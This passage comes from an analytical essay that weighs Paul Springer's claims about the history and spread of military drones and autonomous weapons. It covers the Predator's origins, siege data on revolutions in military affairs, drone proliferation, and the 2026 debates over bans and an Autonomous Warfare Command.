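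It explains the scale and the hurry much better. Al-Qaeda also mattered before 2001. In September 2000 the CIA began flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan, and one of them filmed a tall man in white robes whom analysts took to be Osama bin Laden. This gave the project to arm the Predator an urgent purpose. Springer traces the conflict back to the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, and if it began then, his dates are less of a problem. The number of drones soared after the September 11 attacks. Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, said in 2008 that the military had more than 5,000 unmanned aircraft, 25 times as many as in 2001. Most were small machines that soldiers launched by hand, not Predators.

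His other explanation has a more serious timing problem. In the 2015 essay he argues that as roadside bombs killed more Americans in Iraq, the United States looked for a way to wage war from afar, and that the obvious solution was to replace people with machines. Those deaths came after the invasion of March 2003, so they cannot have caused the earlier Predator strikes. By the time of the invasion, Predators had been firing missiles in Afghanistan for well over a year, and in November 2002 one had killed a group of al-Qaeda suspects in Yemen.

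They probably increased demand later. Predators and other aircraft watched roads for people planting bombs, and soldiers sent small ground robots such as the PackBot to deal with the devices. But these machines helped troops who were still on the roads. The strikes in Pakistan and Yemen were closer to war from afar, and they had more to do with reaching al-Qaeda's leaders in places where the United States did not want to send soldiers. Springer seems to have conflated the causes of these two expansions.

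### Was there a line of descent?

In *Automating Violence*, a doctoral dissertation on American drones from 1900 to 1970, McKinnon (2022) argues that drones developed in "fits and starts", as different people wanted different machines for different purposes, rather than through linear technological progression. He thinks fears about pilots contributed more to the rise of drones than their usefulness in war did. Pilots died, and their grieving families could take political action. An enemy could capture and torture pilots, and some pilots turned against the war they were fighting.

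The China flights are good evidence for this, but the 1970s are not. Under the peace agreement of 1973, North Vietnam returned 591 American prisoners, most of them aircrew, so the fear of captured pilots should have been at its strongest. The Air Force spent heavily on drones for a few years, then abandoned them because they cost too much and did too little. Fear seems to have given officials a reason to want drones, while cost and performance decided whether they kept them. McKinnon's study also stops 25 years before the Predator, so it cannot show why that aircraft succeeded.

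In *Autonomy Now, Ukraine, Iran, China, and the Drone Revolution*, an episode of their podcast, the political scientists Schneider and Macdonald try to explain why the United States went "all in" on the Predator and Reaper. Their answer, which is "not a story of inevitability", is that people with strong beliefs about technology compete for influence, the armed services adopt or resist those beliefs, and a shock such as a war gives some of them an opening. The resulting budgets, they say, then shape what the military buys for years.

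The Predator depended on a stubborn designer, a Turkish order, a war in Bosnia, and civilian officials who pushed the aircraft through with almost no help from the armed services. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, then took it over from the Army. If any of these had been missing, the Predator might have ended up in a warehouse like the Amber prototypes. Someone else might still have built something similar, since GPS and satellite links were becoming available to everyone. By 2012 China was showing the CH-4, which looks much like a Reaper, but it may just be a copy, in which case it is weak evidence of what would have happened without the original.

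Springer agrees with these writers more than his sequence of machines suggests. He treats the war with al-Qaeda as the shock that opened the way for the Predator and Reaper. Like McKinnon, he stresses that a drone has no pilot to be captured, and he remarks in his podcast with Whitt that "there's no grieving family if you lose a robot". He never says that the Firebee's designers produced the Predator. But he tells the history as a progression toward the autonomous weapon, whereas McKinnon, Schneider and Macdonald see choices that could have gone another way. The history of reconnaissance drones supports their view better, since the most successful of these aircraft was still operated by a human crew.

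### The Predator and Reaper in 2026

The Air Force retired the Predator in March 2018. The Reaper is still in service in 2026, but the Air Force stopped ordering it several years ago. It is suited to undefended airspace. In March and April 2025, the Houthi movement in Yemen shot down seven Reapers, each worth roughly $30 million, in about six weeks.

In *The Future Hands shaping the US's Unmanned Arsenal*, recorded in the spring of 2025, Macdonald and Schneider describe an Air Force moving away from the Reaper and towards the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that would accompany piloted fighters and carry extra weapons for them. Anduril, a young defence firm, and General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, both flew prototypes in 2025. A fighter pilot is meant to direct several drones at once, so each will have to do much more of its own flying than a Predator did.

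## What does Springer say this history teaches about how autonomy spreads, and is he right?

### Revolutions in military affairs

Springer thinks that armed robots and cyber weapons are causing a revolution in military affairs, a combined change in technology, doctrine and strategy that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. The idea goes back to Soviet theorists of the 1970s, including Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, whose name appears next to the definition on Springer's slides.

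In his 2015 essay, Springer says that in military revolutions, inventions and experiments usually build up slowly, sometimes for centuries, until some armies learn to use the new weapons well and gain a large advantage. Their rivals then realise their mistake and hurry to adopt the same methods, but by the time most have, some powers have risen and others have fallen. He thinks being first may not be worthwhile, but being last is "almost always a recipe for disaster".

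His main example is gunpowder. The Chinese had it by the eleventh century and Europeans by the thirteenth, yet castles and armoured knights dominated European warfare long afterwards. His slides use the lengths of nine sieges to show the change.

| Period | Sieges | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before effective artillery | Calais 1346–47 (12 months), Cherbourg 1418 (7 months), Rouen 1418–19 (6 months) | 8.3 months |
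| With effective artillery | Harfleur 1449 (17 days), Bayeux 1450 (16 days), Blaye 1451 (5 days) | 12.7 days |
| With redesigned fortresses | Haarlem 1572–73 (7 months), Leiden 1573–74 (12 months), Breda 1624 (9 months) | 9.3 months |

By these figures, artillery cut sieges to about a twentieth of their former length. Engineers then designed fortresses with low, thick walls and angled bastions, and sieges became as long as they had been before artillery.

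Nine hand-picked sieges can't prove much, and some of them fit the pattern badly. The English already had guns at Rouen in 1418, but took the city by starving it. The three quick sieges come from the campaigns in which France drove the English out of Normandy and Gascony, when many garrisons had little hope of relief and so had good reason to surrender early. Haarlem held out for seven months behind mostly medieval walls. The Spanish never took Leiden, and they lifted their blockade for about two months partway through the siege. The direction of change is probably right, but guns and walls account for less of it than the figures imply.

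The example also fits Springer's model less well than he suggests. In the model, the leader loses its advantage because rivals copy it, but the besiegers lost theirs mainly because defenders built better walls. In 1996, the strategist Colin Gray made a similar point about an earlier supposed revolution. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, explains that Gray expected new methods to stop working because their success would give the enemy a reason to counter them. Countermeasures against drones so far include jamming, nets over roads and other drones.

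### Does the first country to adopt robots keep its lead?

In 2015, Springer argued that military robots were extremely unlikely to lock in America's lead, as some of their supporters hope, because of the "low cost of entry". Five years later, in Springer and Whitt's podcast, he called the start-up costs "enormous" and said that making more of a system was relatively easy once it existed. He seems to have meant that the original maker could produce more, not that rivals could easily copy it. His two claims about cost are hard to reconcile unless he had different machines in mind.

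Large, advanced drones are hard to build and use. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt loitering munitions, reconnaissance drones and pilotless combat aircraft. A country needs laboratories, test sites and experience to build such machines, and trained people and communications to use them. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, assembled the first systematic data on which countries had acquired drones. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to want them, but technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated models.

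The technology spread anyway. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016) that "almost a dozen" states had armed drones. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz counted 18 in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, using data through 2019. The number of countries with military drones of any kind rose from about 60 in 2010 to 95 in 2019, according to a Bard College report described by Pickrell (2019). These counts don't measure how well each country could use its drones, and they predate the full-scale war in Ukraine.

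That war has made it much cheaper to start using attack drones. Wirtz cites an estimate that a small one can cost $500 and that ten can disable a $10 million Russian tank. Armed groups can afford these drones too. The Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and rebels in Myanmar have since used similar methods against the army. But *Drone usage by militant groups* (2018) found that adoption varied a good deal with the conflict's setting and the group's aims and abilities.

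Iran's Shahed-136 shows how far a lead can erode. It is a propeller-driven flying bomb that steers itself to preset coordinates, so it has more in common with the V-1 than with the Predator. Russia bought Shaheds in 2022 and then built thousands of its own. By the end of 2025 the United States, which Springer called the foremost developer of military robots, had sent a squadron of drones based on the Iranian design to the Middle East.

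Autonomy also faces barriers besides money. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) blames entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base for holding back autonomous drones in the American forces. He draws on his time as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian specialists. Building the drones in very large numbers would also require substitutes for Chinese parts, and those substitutes do not yet exist. Steckler expects a major war to remove most of these obstacles, but perhaps too late.

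Springer is therefore right that an early lead is unlikely to last, but the low cost of entry is only part of the reason. A country that invents a weapon can be slow to reorganise its army around it, while a poorer country at war reorganises because it has to. Springer's model allows for this because it includes doctrine as well as technology.

### Do machines make it easier to use force?

Springer's main evidence is a contrast between Reagan's long deliberation over Libya in 1986 and the remote strikes that later presidents ordered. He admits in *Outsourcing War to Machines* that it is hard to know how much each later president wrestled with the decision, but he considers it undeniable that being able to strike remotely weakened the old inhibitions. In the podcast he calls the political consequences of risking robots "almost nil". He adds that a president must notify Congress before sending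 troops into danger, but not necessarily before sending machines.

The risk in 1986 was real, since the United States lost one bomber and its crew of two, but the later strikes also differed in other ways. Reagan was attacking a government with its own air defences. His successors were mostly attacking militants, after Congress had authorised force against al-Qaeda in 2001, and some of the governments concerned had quietly agreed to the strikes. Presidents could also attack without risking pilots before they had armed drones, as Bill Clinton did in August 1998 when he fired cruise missiles at targets in Afghanistan and Sudan. The Predator added the ability to watch a particular person for days and to strike repeatedly.

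A second Libyan case gives Springer better support. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its part in the air campaign did not amount to "hostilities" under the law on war powers, partly because so few Americans were in danger. Most of the aircraft had pilots, so the case shows that low risk loosens legal restraints whether it comes from drones or from a weak enemy. In 2016 Obama worried that a president with an arsenal of drones could carry on wars around the world with little public debate, as Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) note in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, a survey of the research, concludes that removing the risk to pilots makes some states, especially democracies, more likely to attack suspected militants.

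Having no pilot aboard can also make it easier not to fight. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A dead or captured pilot would have made that decision much harder. Drones probably make small attacks more common and some of the resulting crises less dangerous.

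Springer also argued in 2015 that drone strikes "almost certainly" inspire attacks on whatever targets the enemy can reach, often civilian ones. The evidence is against him here. Schwartz and colleagues compared countries that obtained armed drones between 2001 and 2019 and found that their drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism. Governments that buy drones may be stepping up other measures at the same time, so the drones may not explain the whole difference, but there is no sign of the general increase that Springer's argument implies.

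All this evidence concerns aircraft that people fly from a distance. Full autonomy would not make pilots any safer, but it would remove the operators, who might refuse an order. Springer told Whitt that he could imagine a president with an army of "machine mercenaries" that would carry out orders whether or not they were constitutional. This is his best reason for treating autonomy as a separate danger, though no past war provides evidence for or against it.

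### Would a war between machines stay bloodless?

Springer says some enthusiasts, whom he doesn't name, hope that robots will fight each other and the losing side will then give in. He compares them to the early air power theorists Giulio Douhet of Italy, Hugh Trenchard of Britain and Billy Mitchell of the United States. He says they believed that air fleets would fight for control of the sky and that the loser would surrender rather than be bombed with no defence. He writes that nearly a century of air war has shown this to be "farcical". In the podcast, he predicts that the winner of a robot war would have to turn its machines on the other side's population, perhaps to the point of genocide.

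Springer makes the theorists sound gentler than they were. Douhet expected bombers to attack cities with explosives, fire and poison gas until the people demanded peace. He thought such a war would be short, but he didn't expect it to be almost without casualties.

The analogy supports Springer's main point, because Germany fought on for months after losing control of the air and did not surrender until enemy armies had overrun it. Japan is a less clear case. It surrendered without an invasion of its main islands, shortly after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, but only after bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of people. The best counterexample is the Kosovo war of 1999, in which Serbia gave up the province after 78 days of bombing and NATO lost no one in combat. But Serbia's survival was not at stake, and Springer says that states endure the most in wars of national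 survival. His lesson seems sound for those wars and doubtful for smaller ones.

Ukraine suggests that even he imagines too orderly a sequence, since neither side waited to defeat the other's machines before using its own against people. Salinas and LeVay (2025), in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, cite estimates that drones cause 60 to 70 per cent of casualties there, though later in the article they give the same range for damaged and destroyed Russian equipment instead. *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article on unmanned war, plausibly argues that people will remain the target because their suffering does more than the loss of machines to change what a government is willing to do.

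### The case against a drone revolution

Springer's lessons matter less if there is no revolution in warfare, and Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) make a serious case that drones had not caused one. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which enthusiasts had cited as proof. They concluded that drones had not favoured the attacker, helped the weaker side or made close combat unnecessary.

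Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in 2020, is the most striking case. The two countries had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion to Armenia's $638 million. Turkey supplied Azerbaijan with drones, jamming units and experienced personnel. Armenia's air defences were weak and badly placed, and Azerbaijan's drones lost much of their advantage once Armenia brought in better Russian equipment. In the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines and then fought in the streets, while fog kept the drones away.

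Calcara and colleagues explain this by the contest between hiding and finding that has shaped air warfare since the 1960s. A missile can probably hit anything that radar can detect, so aircraft need jamming, decoys, good intelligence and skilled crews to survive. Drones need this support as much as piloted aircraft do, and rich countries can provide more of it.

This is a strong argument about large drones, and the seven Reapers that the Houthis shot down in 2025 support it. But the study covered only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms and appeared in the spring of 2022, before cheap small drones dominated the fighting in Ukraine. A $500 drone can survive by being one of thousands. Salinas and LeVay argue that such machines are forcing armies to reorganise, as the arquebus, the musket's forerunner, did when Spain combined it with pikes in a formation called the tercio. Springer's slides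 also show the tercio, followed by the thinner Swedish formations that came after it. Salinas and LeVay agree with him that an advantage in war is "only leased".

Wirtz takes a middle position. He thinks it is too early to judge drones across the full range of battles, and notes reports from Ukraine that drones work better after artillery has disrupted jamming and air defences.

Small drones have probably changed land warfare enough to meet Springer's definition of a revolution, but so far the revolution is mostly in cheap, accurate weapons with human pilots. Steckler found in August 2026 that drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed significant involvement from pilots. He wrote that artificial intelligence had greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes on Iran without bringing strategic success or changing how America fights.

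### An arms race or a ban?

In 2015 Springer thought that some country would almost certainly attack with autonomous weapons unless an international agreement prevented it, and that the weapons' success might set off an arms race. He called for an outright ban and said only the United States could lead the effort.

Springer expects others to copy a successful weapon, and the history of Israel's radar-hunting Harpy partly supports him. China bought some in the 1990s and eventually displayed a very similar weapon of its own, but that took decades and was hardly a race. The present rush toward autonomy owes more to the war in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone and gives both sides a reason to build drones that can work without it.

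By 2018 Springer was writing that there was "no way to put the genie back in the bottle", because military robots were too effective for anyone to give up voluntarily, but he still wanted preventive measures. These positions are compatible if he meant that remotely piloted aircraft would stay and that governments could still forbid the fully autonomous kind. But he also expected autonomous weapons to be extremely effective, so by his own reasoning governments would be reluctant to give those up too.

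Past bans give Springer some grounds for hope. In 1995, before any army had widely used lasers designed to blind people, governments agreed to prohibit them. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. This counts against his claim that no ban can succeed without American leadership. But blinding lasers were never very important to armies, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

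Governments discussed autonomous weapons again at a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026. They agreed to work out possible rules by 2028 but left open whether these would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Springer was right that American opposition would be a serious obstacle, but American support alone would not have been enough, because Russia could still have blocked an agreement.

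The United States can lead in weaker ways. *Proliferated Drones*, a project of the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that basic drone technology had already spread too far to stop, but that the United States could slow the spread of components such as advanced autonomy and influence other countries by its example. In 2015, for instance, the US government began requiring buyers of its military drones to accept principles for their proper use.

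The United States is now setting the opposite example. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He spoke of an "autonomous and robotic revolution" with enormous implications for equipment, doctrine and organisation (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Springer could have said the same, but he would have drawn a different conclusion. The command will not necessarily let machines choose their own targets, since much of its work is buying cheap drones and training people to use them. But it is a large investment in the kind of weapon that Springer wanted Washington to restrain.

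A memo issued nine days after the Geneva conference ended set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The team preparing it is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out that France went on to win the war. Springer's table of sieges includes part of that recovery. In 1449 the French took 17 days to recapture Harfleur, which Henry V had captured a few weeks before Agincourt.
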